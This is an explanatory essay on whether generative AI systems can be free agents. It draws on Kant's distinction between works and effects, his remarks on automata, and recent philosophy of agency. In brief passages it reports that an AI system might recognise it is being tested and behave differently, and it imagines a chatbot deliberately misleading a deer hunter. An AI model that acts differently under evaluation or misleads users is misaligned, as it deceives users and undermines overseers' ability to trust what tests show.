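# Can Generative AI Systems Be Free Agents?

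## What the question asks, and of which system

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in training. The best known are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, draft documents and write code. Developers have also connected such systems to web browsers, payment forms and laboratory equipment, so some now carry out tasks as well as describe how to do them.

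Whether any of these systems acts freely depends partly on which kind of explanation fits what it does. People usually explain a person's actions by what she wanted, believed and decided, and a machine's by how its makers built it and what its users put in. Both kinds of explanation seem to fit a chatbot's reply, which is a fairly recent difficulty. René Descartes held in the seventeenth century that the apt use of words across endlessly varied situations was the one reliable outward sign of thought, and no machine could use words this way until language models did, a few years ago. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that this breaks the old practical link between fluent language and a mind.

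### How a model produces text

Every such system is built around a model, a neural network that passes numbers through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and the weights determine what the network computes from a given input. Developers set these weights by training the network rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they run the network over an enormous body of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of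 specialised chips.

Predicting the next token is more demanding than it may sound. A network that continues a half-finished multiplication correctly needs something like the procedure for multiplying, and one that continues a story well needs some model of what the characters want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make this point in *The Persona Selection Model* about base models, which are networks that have only been pre-trained.

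A base model continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and a character labelled "Assistant", adjusting the weights until the Assistant's turns come out the way they want. Part of this post-training uses selected datasets, and part is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that are correct. Developers choose what the training rewards, but they do not write a rule for each reply.

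Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a poem about rain. The software places the request in a dialogue, followed by an empty turn for the Assistant. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers, some of which (the attention layers) carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. The weights stay the same throughout. Eventually the user has a new eight-line poem in which rain drums on a tin roof, a detail the user didn't ask for.

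Many newer systems write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. They still generate text one token at a time, but these intermediate steps become part of the input from which the model produces its answer.

### From model to agent system

A model on its own only maps an input to probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system a customer uses, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. In an agent system, developers put the model in a loop with a task, a memory and a set of tools, and the model's outputs trigger those tools.

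*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes the simple mechanism that lets Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments, search the web. Its developers gave the model a list of available commands before the task. When the model's output contained the word "GOOGLE" followed by search terms, ordinary software ran the search and returned the results to the model as new text, which could then affect its next output. If the command instead operates a payment form or a robotic arm, the model's output has effects outside the conversation.

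The second invented example is of this kind. A user asks an agent system to buy a train ticket to Leeds for Friday morning and says nothing about refunds. The system opens a booking site and finds two fares for the same train, one non-refundable at £38 and one refundable at £45. Its chain of thought includes a remark that travel plans often change. It buys the £45 ticket.

### Which entity might be the agent

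"Did the AI choose the dearer ticket?" has no single subject. At least five candidates had a part in the purchase.

| Candidate | What it is | Part in the ticket purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the function they compute, the same for every user | Computes the probabilities at each step |
| Running conversation | The model at work on one exchange | Holds the request, the fares and the intermediate reasoning |
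| Character | The assistant that the replies present | The "I" of "I chose the refundable fare" |
| Agent system | The model together with its loop, tools, memory and task | Searches the site and pays |
| Company or user | The people who trained, configured or instructed the system | Set the task and any standing instructions |

Philosophers have argued mostly about the first three. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the debate in *Where is the Mind?* David Chalmers, who has done much to organise the debate, rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract object, doesn't change as a conversation goes on, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because a data centre in New York may process one step of a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

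The remaining candidate is the conversation. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the thing that users address as a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. On his account, the thread survives even if the company switches to another model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree, because the new model has to rebuild every internal state from the transcript with different weights. They conclude that such a conversation hosts two successive minds, if it hosts any. Jonathan Birch doubts that there is a lasting entity here. He thinks the persisting conversation partner is an illusion, because too little besides the transcript connects one computational step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply in part by counting the connections. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, processes the 101st token,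 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers draw on 100 earlier positions, which makes 64,000 separate channels of information from the preceding text. This answers the objection that only the transcript connects the steps, but Beckmann and Butlin need further evidence that what passes along the channels belongs to a mind.

The character is a different sort of candidate. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story that a base model completed, in which David writes his ex-colleague Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. It makes sense to say that David wants the job, but it does not follow that the network wants one. Marks and colleagues think that the Assistant in a chatbot's dialogue is a character in roughly the same way, and that users are mainly dealing with this character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes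 further and defends the view that the character plausibly has a mind, because ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well. On this view, the underlying model only runs the simulation and has no mind, so the two candidates get opposite answers for the same conversation.

It is unclear how cleanly the Assistant character can be separated from the underlying network. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it wrote no poem. It continued the request as if it were a fragment of a programmer's notebook file, which suggests that the Assistant largely depends on the dialogue format. But in another test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user turn about a coin toss, where heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads"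 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, although it was writing the user's words. The base model showed no such preference across many variants of the test. So preferences that look like the Assistant's can appear outside the Assistant's own turns. Marks and colleagues treat neither observation as decisive, and they leave open whether all goal-directed behaviour comes from the character or some comes from the network itself.

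The last two candidates matter most for systems that act. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people outside the system still set most of its final goals, and that the system has latitude in choosing sub-goals and the means of reaching them. Suppose the company that runs the ticket service had added a standing instruction to prefer refundable fares if the difference is under £10. The agent system would then favour refundable tickets quite reliably. The same model in a rival's service, instructed to minimise cost, would buy the £38 fare. "It prefers refundable tickets" would be true of the first agent system but false of the model, and the preference might be better described as the company's.

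### Agency, aboutness and freedom

In computer science, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Philosophers usually require more. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, following the philosopher Helen Steward, count something as an agent if some things are up to it. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees: to represent its surroundings, have goals, assign expected value to possible behaviours, decide between them, plan, learn from surprises, and do all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room have these capacities only to a small degree, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either has some claim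 to be an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also want a threshold for counting as an agent, because people rightly treat an agent differently from a thing with a few agent-like features. In 2024 they judged that language models fell short of it, though some designs for agent systems suggested how it might be reached. That judgement is now two years old. People who use the two approaches can also agree on how a system works and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

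Most of the philosophical arguments concern a more demanding notion, intentional agency, which is the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The agent system in the ticket example would have intentional agency only if something inside it functioned as a belief about the fares and something else functioned as a desire, perhaps to spare the user a loss.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Despite the name, it does not mean doing something on purpose. A road map is about a region only because people made it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's belief seems to be about the region without anyone having to interpret it, and philosophers call this original intentionality. The word "rain" in the chatbot's poem is certainly about rain for the reader. It is much harder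 to say whether it is about rain for the system, and even if it is, that would not show that the system wrote the poem on purpose.

Free will is hard to define without taking sides. At a minimum, having it means that some of an agent's actions are up to the agent, but theories differ over what that requires. The oldest dispute concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of a system at one time fixes every later state. Compatibilists hold that a determined action can be free, for instance because it came from the agent's own reasons and would have been different had those reasons been different. Incompatibilists deny this. Steward holds the stronger view that a fully determined world could contain no agents at all.

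Whether computers are candidates for free agency at all depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it affects, whatever material plays that role. If functionalism is true, being made of silicon does not in itself prevent a system from having beliefs or making decisions. John Searle rejected functionalism about consciousness, which he thought depends on the causal powers of biological matter.

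### Four questions in one

The question "Is it a free agent?" often covers four separate questions: whether a system is an agent, whether it is free, whether it is conscious, and whether it is responsible for what it does. The answers can differ for the same system. A robot vacuum cleaner may count as a minimal agent, but nobody thinks it is free or blames it for what it breaks. A dog is conscious and acts on its desires, yet few people would hold it morally responsible. The law holds companies responsible for their contracts, although companies feel nothing. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for an AI system that pursues goals with some independence while its objectives come from people. Such a system has agency in a functional sense, but calling it an agentic tool implies nothing about whether it is responsible for what it does.

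Three of the questions are linked, because moral responsibility is usually thought to require freedom, and freedom to require agency. If the ticket system is not an agent, then on this view it is neither free nor responsible, and the user who wanted the £7 back should complain to the company. If it is an agent, it may or may not be free. Philosophers disagree about where consciousness fits. Neither Chai and Railton nor van Lier and Muñoz-Gil include it in their definitions of agency, but other philosophers think that nothing without experience could really want or choose anything.

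### What can count as evidence

The evidence on these questions falls into five kinds: conceptual arguments, behavioural tests, studies of the inner workings of models, observation of agent systems in use, and surveys and legal rulings. The conceptual arguments have to come first, because the same observation supports different conclusions under different criteria. Suppose the ticket system kept buying refundable fares when plans were uncertain and cheap ones when they were firm. Under a behavioural criterion, which concerns only what a system does in given circumstances, this would count directly in favour of agency. Under a functional criterion, which concerns the causal roles of internal states, it would be a reason to examine the model. A follower of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that a free will gives itself its own law, would ask where the system's ends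 came from, which its purchases could not show.

Behavioural tests come next because they supply the patterns that researchers then try to explain by studying a model's internals. Observation in use shows whether these findings hold when no researcher has set up the choice. Surveys and court rulings record what people and courts attribute to these systems. They bear on responsibility in practice, but only indirectly on agency, since people readily see a mind behind fluent language whether or not there is one.

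## Kant on works and effects: are AI outputs made or merely caused?

One way to deny that a chatbot acts freely is to deny that it makes anything. On this view, the system caused the eight lines about rain, as cold causes a frost pattern on a window, but did not make them. The distinction comes from section 43 of Kant's *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), which explains how art differs from nature, science and handicraft.

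### The distinction in section 43

Kant distinguishes art from nature as making (*facere*) from acting or operating in general (*agere*). Making results in a work (*opus*), while operating results in an effect (*effectus*). Kant's *agere* is much broader than "action", which philosophers now tend to reserve for what agents do on purpose. For example, frost operates on a window pane, and the pattern on the glass is its effect.

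Kant holds that making requires freedom, which he explains here as a will (*Willkür*, the power to choose) that places reason at the basis of its actions. By "art" he means skilled production generally, so his discussion covers shoes and watches as well as poems. He does not require beauty, originality or feeling at this point. A clumsy poem can be a work, so the quality of the chatbot's verse does not affect whether it is one.

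Kant also uses "free" in another sense in the same section. He calls an art free if people practise it as play, for its own sake, and contrasts it with handicraft, which they practise for the wage. A smith who shoes horses for money works on request, but he still produces horseshoes through a will that uses reason. So the fact that a chatbot only writes on request does not show that its poem cannot be a work.

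Bees build such regular cells that people like to call the honeycomb a work of art, but Kant thinks they are speaking by analogy. Once people remember that the bees do not reason about their work, they attribute the comb to instinct, and if they still call it art, they credit it to the Creator. Orderly and useful form is therefore not enough to make something the work of whatever produced it. The producer must have reasoned, and if it did not, the credit may belong to someone earlier in the chain of causes.

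Kant's example of the hewn wood shows how people recognise a work when they have never met its maker. Someone who finds the wood while searching a bog says straight away that it is a product of art. The finder infers from its shape alone that its cause had an end in view and that the wood owes its form to that end.

Kant then adds that, in a looser sense, people see art wherever a representation of a thing must have existed in its cause before the thing itself did, even if the cause, like the bees, could not have thought of it. But when people call something a work of art without qualification, he says, they always mean a work of man. It is probably fairer to read this remark as a report on usage in 1790, when human beings were the only known producers of poems and shoes, than as a definition. As a definition, it would exclude all machines, whatever we discovered about them.

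### The argument applied to the poem

The case against generative AI that starts from this distinction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A product is a work only if it comes about through a will that places reason at the basis of its actions. Any other product is an effect.
2. A generative AI system has no such will.
3. The system, and nobody else, produced the poem about rain.
4. Therefore the poem is an effect and not a work.

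The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 does not require an artist to foresee the finished work. *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?* (2025) defends the view that visual artefacts always have emergent properties, which nobody can plan from the outset. If that is right, no painter has the finished picture in mind before starting. Kant can accept this, because in section 47 he asks only that the producer think of something as an end, since otherwise the product would be "a mere product of chance". In section 48 he describes how an artist arrives at the right form through many attempts, slowly and even painfully improving it. A human poet might hit on the tin roof by accident and keep it because it suits the poem. The chatbot's tin roof came from a series of random draws among likely tokens, and whether anything in the system then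 kept it for a purpose is a question for premise 2.

Kant takes it as known that bees do not deliberate, and his verdict on the honeycomb depends on this. He does not infer it from the comb, and we cannot infer from the poem that the chatbot does not deliberate. The honeycomb therefore supports premise 2 less than it appears to. The comparison between the chatbot's training and the bees' instinct is also weaker than it looks. If the user adds that the poem is for a funeral, the chatbot will probably drop its cheerful images. That resembles a response to a reason, although it could also be a learned association between funerals and sombre words.

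A shorter Kantian argument is that art requires freedom, AI systems are incapable of freedom, and therefore AI systems cannot make art. This argument is also valid, and it may satisfy someone who only wants to know about art. But it is useless for finding out whether AI systems are free, because one of its premises is that they cannot be.

The form of a work has become a poor guide to the kind of maker behind it. This weakens any argument from the poem's form to a maker with an end in view, which is how the finder of the hewn wood reasons. *Judging AI-generated paintings* notes that many viewers find it difficult to tell such paintings from human ones. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* points out that a similar product does not show a similar process, even for systems designed to depart from established styles.

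Just before section 43 of *Kant's Critique of Judgement* (1914), J. H. Bernard's translation, Kant describes a host who had no nightingale and delighted his guests by hiding a boy in a bush to imitate one with a reed. Once people learn of such a trick, Kant writes, nobody listens for long, although the sound is exactly the same. They had expected nature, not art. Listeners who learn that a song came from a chatbot often have the reverse complaint. Holtgrave, in *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), quotes the songwriter Nick Cave's answer to a fan who had sent him lyrics that ChatGPT produced in his style. Cave replied that songs arise out of suffering and that data doesn't suffer. Kant sets a different requirement in section 43, where he asks for reason in the maker and does not mention suffering.

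The inference from the wood still shows that a well-formed poem on the requested subject is very unlikely to have come about without an end in view somewhere in its history. Premise 3 is vulnerable here because that end need not have been the system's.

### Whose work the poem might be

For Kant, a honeycomb is not the bees' work, but it may still be a work if a being with reason designed the bees to build it. A chatbot certainly has makers and users with reason, so a poem it produces could be a work without being the chatbot's own work.

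Kant's distinction between art and science counts against a user's claim to have made a poem about rain, even though she wanted one and got it. Kant does not call something art if people can do it as soon as they know what result they want. His example is Petrus Camper, an anatomist who described exactly how the best shoe must be made but surely could not have made one. A user who types one line is in a weaker position than Camper, who at least knew how the shoe should go together. A user who spends a week revising her requests and rejecting drafts has a better claim, because she has acquired some skill.

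The developers take the Creator's place in the comparison, but they fit it badly because the Creator in Kant's example intends the cells, while the developers intended a system that answers requests acceptably. None of them thought of this poem or could have predicted it. The people whose poems are in the training data each had ends in view when they wrote them, and some presumably wrote about rain and tin roofs, but none had an end in view for this poem.

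It may be a mistake to classify the whole poem as either a work or an effect. The hewn wood owes its shape to a person and its grain to a tree, and nobody has to decide which of the two the whole object is. Similarly, the poem is about rain because of the user's purpose, and it answers the request at all largely because of the developers' purpose. The tin roof may not have been part of anyone's purpose, in which case it would be an effect within a work.

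In practice, people have assigned authorship for various reasons. In *Art and Artificial Intelligence*, Hermerén recounts how Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a picture by the French collective Obvious, for $432,500 in 2018. The auction house listed the generative adversarial network, the type of model that produced the image, as sole author. The critic Kieran Browne concluded that this attribution was good business for Christie's. Hermerén also cites Jon McCormack and colleagues, who allow that "an AI created this artwork" might be literally true but see little more agency in it than in a word processor creating a letter. Copyright offices and courts apply their own tests, which need not follow Kant.

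### Genius and fine art

Most writers who apply Kant to AI are interested in fine art, for which he sets a higher standard. He argues in section 46 that every art presupposes rules, but that no rule based on a concept can determine whether something is beautiful. An artist therefore cannot work out a rule for beauty in advance and follow it. The rule has to come from the artist's own nature, through a talent Kant calls genius.

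For Kant, genius produces things for which no definite rule exists, so originality is its first property. Since nonsense can also be original, works of genius must also serve as models for others. The genius cannot explain how the work came about. Kant writes that Newton could lay out every step of his discoveries for others to follow, while Homer could not show how his ideas came together, because he did not know.

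Some of Kant's account of genius fits a language model surprisingly well. Nobody can state the rule that led to the tin roof, and the developers didn't write one. The chatbot's inability to explain its choices doesn't disqualify it on Kant's account, since Homer couldn't explain his either. But the lack of a statable rule isn't enough for genius, because nobody can give the rule for the next number on a roulette wheel either. Kant also requires academic training and the judgement to discard what fails, so a system would need more than novelty to qualify. Vidmar Jovanović's *A New Look at Kant's Genius* accordingly treats genius as having several components, including a productive imagination and the capacity to develop taste.

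In *Will artificial intelligence be a genius painter?*, Ge and Ziche (2025) take from Kant a scale of three types of person, the blockhead, the great mind and the genius, and conclude that AI art programs can reach the second type but not the third. On their view, the programs can produce "general art" but not beautiful art. Ge and Ziche thereby concede a great deal about freedom, because Kant's great minds, such as Newton, think and invent for themselves. Section 43 also ties all art, including the ordinary kind, to a will that uses reason. If AI programs literally produced general art in that sense, they would already have such a will, contrary to premise 2. Ge and Ziche's conclusion is easier to defend if "general art" describes the products and implies nothing about how they were produced.

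Servaña's *Kantian Ontological Æsthetics* (2026) separates the maker from the product more clearly. On a strict reading of section 46, AI images are not fine art, because the systems follow algorithms and have no genius. But for Kant, judging whether an object is beautiful concerns its form and the play of imagination and understanding that it prompts in the viewer. Servaña infers that an AI image can be truly beautiful whatever its origin.

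This seems right for beauty as such, since Kant finds flowers beautiful without asking who made them. It is less clear for the beauty of art, because in section 48 Kant requires anyone who judges a thing as beautiful art to consider what it was supposed to be, which involves the maker's purpose. Even so, Servaña's separation means that a reader may be right to find the rain poem beautiful and still have learned nothing about whether the chatbot has a will.

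### Tool, agent or medium

Outside Kant scholarship, the same disagreement is over what an image generator contributes to a picture. Those at one end describe the generator as an artist. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Holtgrave quotes, holds that people create the code but the algorithm is the "artistic" agent, because no human directly makes the end product. Marian Mazzone and Ahmed Elgammal called their own system, AICAN, an almost autonomous artist. They trained it on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art, both to stay close to that art and to avoid any established style. They wrote that the machine chooses the subject, style and colours of each picture.

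Hermerén asks what "chooses" could mean in that sentence, using Margaret Boden's distinction between two kinds of autonomy. One is the autonomy of a self-organising program, which can change itself and produce results its programmer never anticipated, and the other is human freedom, which involves reasoning, motives and plans. AICAN surprised its developers, which is evidence of unpredictability and perhaps of self-organisation. But dice are also unpredictable, so surprise alone does not bring a system closer to human freedom.

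Holtgrave defends the opposite view, that AI is a tool. He asks whether we need to describe AI as an agent when a human agent is already present, though he does not claim that such a description is impossible. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. At first the robot's pictures often go wrong, but with practice the painter learns which instructions lead to which results and comes to use the robot as confidently as a brush. A bystander without this knowledge sees two agents, and may complain that the robot really made the picture. Holtgrave thinks the bystander sees a second agent only because they do not understand the device. He remarks that a toaster's agency is a bad explanation for why it burned someone's hair.

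Two objections to this view are that nobody fully understands a neural network and that its outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same. Holtgrave replies to the first that photographers master their cameras without knowing all the physics. He replies to the second that an artist who deliberately leaves something to chance, as the Dadaists did, does not gain a collaborator. Both replies are good, and they also work well for the ticket purchase, where the user who wanted the £38 fare had not yet learned to write "cheapest" in the prompt.

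The tool view's weak point is a case that Holtgrave himself raises, that a labourer on a building site can be both a tool in the builder's project and an agent. An experienced foreman may know exactly what to say to get a straight wall out of a particular bricklayer, but the bricklayer is still an agent. Holtgrave answers that when a labourer's work fails, the foreman's lack of know-how is not a plausible explanation. But sometimes it is, and it remains to be shown that the explanation for every failure of an AI system lies with the user. The tool view therefore gives good reason to leave the system's agency out of an account of how a picture came about, but it does not establish that the system has no agency.

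Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, reject both descriptions for the image generator Midjourney. Against the view that it is an agent, they give the example of one person pouring wine into a glass while another photographs the splashes. Neither controls the ripples and bubbles, so the wine is autonomous in a minimal sense, yet nobody would credit the wine for the photographs. One could answer that Midjourney, unlike wine, follows a self-contained procedure. Young and Terrone reply that an agent in this sense has no intentions, and that co-authors need to be agents of the same sort.

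The argument against the view that generative AI is a tool concerns control. A drum machine that behaves unpredictably is broken, while Midjourney is unpredictable when it works as intended. Watercolour also spreads in ways the painter cannot fully control, but she still decides where the house goes and how large it is. Someone who asks Midjourney for a watercolour of a London street leaves the buildings and the passers-by to the system.

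They conclude that Midjourney is an artistic medium and that using it resembles gardening. A gardener sows, prunes, and adjusts her next step to what grows. She has real control but cannot fix the exact shape of a sunflower, and a prompter who revises a request after each image is in much the same position. How well the comparison holds depends on the product. A generator that let its user set the place and size of every object would be closer to a brush, and might count as a tool by their criterion.

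The gardening view also fits the mixed verdict on the rain poem. A garden is the gardener's work, although the outline of each leaf is an effect of growth. Young and Terrone can say this because they assume that plants have no ends of their own to put into the design. They assume the same of Midjourney, since they see no reason to think that generative AI systems have mental states. The wine and sunflower examples would not persuade someone who doubted that assumption.

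### From the output back to the maker

Even if the poem is not the chatbot's work under Kant's definition, the chatbot might still be free. Free agents often produce mere effects, such as footprints and sneezes, and many free acts, such as turning down a bribe, produce no object at all. The ticket purchase produces only a booking, but it is a more natural place to look for a choice than the poem is.

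Under Kant's definition, if a system has no will that acts on reasons, nothing it produces is its own work, however beautiful or unexpected, and any credit belongs to people or to nobody. But if some output were clearly a work, and no person's purpose accounted for the features that make it one, the system would need to have had a purpose of its own. Ruling out people's purposes is very hard for the rain poem, because the request, the training and the poems in the training data together account for so much of it. Doing so would take evidence about how the system arrived at its words, and an account of what a will is, which Kant takes for granted in section 43.

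## Kant on automata, organisms and the free will

Kant could take the will for granted in section 43 because he had explained it in his books on ethics. He wrote in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), now usually called the *Groundwork*, that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it, whereas someone who repays a loan because she thinks borrowers ought to repay is acting on her idea of a rule. Kant calls the capacity to act on such an idea the will, and identifies it with reason in its practical use.

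### Self-given law

For Kant, a will is autonomous if the law it follows comes from its own reason, and heteronomous if the law comes from anywhere else, including the person's own desires. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because honest shops keep their customers is following a rule that depends on her wanting customers. This is heteronomy, even though nobody has given her an order. She would act autonomously if she gave correct change because she could not consistently want everyone to cheat whenever they could profit from it.

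By this standard the £45 ticket was a heteronomous purchase, whether the preference for refundable fares came from the company's instructions or from some desire in the system. But most tickets that people buy for themselves are heteronomous purchases too, and Kant does not excuse people when they act heteronomously. He holds that a thief who steals because he wants the money is still free, since the thief could have followed the law he broke. Freedom in Kant's sense, the sense at issue here, therefore depends on having the capacity for autonomy. However many of a system's outputs serve someone else's goals, they do not show that it lacks this capacity.

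Kant did not think anyone could prove that the will is free. In the third section of the *Groundwork* he argues for the weaker claim that a being which cannot act except under the idea of freedom is really free for practical purposes, meaning that all the laws that would bind a free being bind it too. He reasons that nobody making a judgement can regard it as the product of an outside impulse, since she would then be attributing the judgement to the impulse rather than to her reason. A convinced determinist choosing between two fares still has to choose, because she cannot just wait to see what the causes will do.

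This condition is hard to apply to the ticket system. In its chain of thought, the system compared two fares and treated both as open, but a chess program also goes through the available moves, and few people would say that it acts under the idea of freedom. It wouldn't help if the system wrote "I could choose either", because its training data is full of such sentences written by people. Kant's condition concerns how a being must think of itself when it judges, and he offers no way of checking from outside whether something meets it.

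### The turnspit and the automaton

Kant's best-known remarks about machines come from a discussion of human beings in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He attacks the theory that an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent. People call a projectile's flight free because nothing pushes it along the way, and they say a clock moves its own hands. Defenders of the theory say human actions are free in a similar way, because they come from the person's own ideas and desires.

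Kant calls it a "wretched subterfuge" to say that a person acts freely because the causes of his action are inside him. Those causes have earlier causes, which go back into a past that is no longer in his power when he acts. This is true whether the causes are ideas or mechanical parts. Leibniz had distinguished a material automaton, moved by matter, from a spiritual automaton, moved by ideas. Kant says that if our freedom were only that of a spiritual automaton, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a clockwork device that turns meat over a fire once somebody has wound it up.

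The other machine is an automaton by Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who exhibited a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck in the 1730s. Kant uses it against philosophers who believe both that God created us and that time belongs to things as they are in themselves. If they were right, he argues, God would be the ultimate cause of everything we do, and a human being would be an automaton like Vaucanson's, which the "Supreme Artist" had built and wound up. Self-consciousness would make it a thinking automaton, but its sense of acting spontaneously would be a delusion.

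In both passages the machine stands for what a person would be if a rival theory were true. Kant assumes that turnspits are not free, which nobody disputes, and he does not discuss what other machines might be capable of. But his argument does count against one defence of AI freedom, that the ticket system decided for itself because no human was pressing buttons when it paid. That is the freedom of a turnspit, which Kant would not accept as real freedom in a person either.

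### One act, two standpoints

Kant illustrates his own solution with the example of a theft. By the law of causality, the theft followed necessarily from what came before it, so it had to happen. Yet under the moral law the thief ought not to have stolen, which makes sense only if he could have refrained. Kant removes the contradiction by distinguishing the thief as he appears in time from the thief as he is in himself. As an appearance, he is subject to causal necessity like every other appearance. As he is in himself, he does not exist in time, so nothing comes before the determination of his will, and he can rightly say that he could have refrained.

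Kant says that if we knew all of a man's motives and all the circumstances that affect them, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free.

Few philosophers now believe in a timeless self, and Kant admitted that his solution was hard to explain clearly. He also offered a more modest version in the *Groundwork*, where he describes the intelligible world as only a standpoint that reason has to take to think of itself as practical. On this reading, we can think about the same person and the same act in two ways. A neuroscientist looks for the causes of the theft, while the thief deciding what to do, or a judge deciding whether to blame him, looks for reasons, and neither kind of explanation depends on a gap in the other.

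Either version removes a common argument against AI freedom. The weights, the prompt and the random draws did produce the poem about rain, but a complete causal account of the theft is also possible, and Kant still holds the thief free. A gap in the causal account would not support the system's freedom, because Kant says that exempting a being's actions from natural law would leave that being to blind chance.

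For Kant, having a maker does not by itself make something unfree. He thought that God's creation of human beings made no difference to their freedom, because God creates them as they are in themselves and does not cause their actions in time. Engineers do work in time, so this defence does not directly apply to chatbots. But a Kantian who objects that chatbots are unfree because they were made still has to explain why this kind of making rules out freedom.

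A Kantian critic therefore has to show that the second kind of account is missing, so that the system has no reason of its own for the output. The chatbot still differs from the thief, because Kant gives a specific reason for taking the second standpoint towards people and no comparable reason for taking it towards machines. Each of us is conscious of the moral law, and he thinks that guilt over a long-past act, which cannot undo anything, would be absurd if we did not regard the act as ours. He also denies that experience could ever reveal freedom, even in human beings, so no observation of a chatbot could establish that it is free in his sense. Critics who want a positive reason to exclude machines have mostly looked to his account of living things instead.

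### From speech to organisms

The most developed argument of this kind is one that Gubelmann published in 2024. It starts from speech act theory, in which J. L. Austin and John Searle treated the basic unit of language as something a speaker does, such as promising, warning or informing. It has five premises:

1. To speak is to act.
2. To act, a being must have intentions.
3. To have intentions, a being must have goals that are its own.
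4. Only an organism, which maintains itself, has goals of its own.
5. A language model is an engineered mechanism and not an organism.

It follows that a language model has no intentions, does not act and does not speak. Gubelmann illustrates this with a tortoise whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out the perfect solution to a passer-by's personal crisis. The tortoise has not told her anything, because it did not intend to help her. Gubelmann thinks it is equally wrong to say that ChatGPT is helping a desperate person who asks it for advice, although ChatGPT is far more likely than a tortoise to give good advice.

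That difference in likelihood matters more than the example suggests. Coincidence fully explains the tortoise's message, but not why a chatbot's advice fits the question thousands of times a day. Something in the system matches answers to problems. It may not be an intention, but the tortoise example gives us no reason to rule that out, so the argument has to rest on its premises.

To test for intentions, Gubelmann asks whether we can distinguish a system that malfunctions from one that does wrong on purpose. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to hunt deer and gets useless advice. For ChatGPT to have intentions, it would have to make sense to ask whether it had failed, or had worked perfectly and misled the hunter to protect the deer. He applies the same test to a robot police officer, imagined by other philosophers, that decides whether to fine a speeding driver or just warn her. A human officer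 can misread a number plate or deliberately write down the wrong number, but Gubelmann says the robot can only predict well or badly.

The test also requires that the wish to protect the deer come from the system's own goal-setting and not from a safety mechanism that the developers added. The test now depends mostly on this condition, because malfunction and strategy have become harder to tell apart. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, warn that a sophisticated system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Such behaviour would be more than bad prediction. A defender of Gubelmann's argument could still say that the system's goal came from training, so the dispute is again about what makes a goal a system's own.

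### The watch and the organism

Premises 4 and 5 draw on section 65 of the *Critique of Judgement*, where Kant compares an organism with a watch. One wheel of a watch can move another but cannot produce it. A watch does not replace its missing parts, repair itself, or make other watches. The parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, as the leaves of a tree feed the branches that grew them. Kant concludes that a machine has only the power to move, while an organism also has a formative power, which it passes on to matter that lacks it.

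Gubelmann divides autonomy into three kinds to make the comparison more exact. Material autonomy is the capacity to keep oneself in existence by organising matter. Cognitive autonomy is the capacity to find one's own means to a goal, and moral autonomy is the capacity to reflect on whether the goal itself is acceptable.

| | Material autonomy | Cognitive autonomy | Moral autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
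| Watch | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | No |
| Crow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Yes | No |

The last row is a significant concession. A watchmaker decides what every part is for, but nobody assigned functions to the parts of the first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. During training, one of its layers apparently developed the function of linking words such as "it" to what they referred to, a problem that engineers had struggled with for decades. Gubelmann calls language models "organismic mechanisms", which should not exist if Kant's division is complete. Kant thought that cognitive and moral autonomy went together, so if a machine can have cognitive autonomy without a living body, it is harder to insist that moral autonomy requires one.

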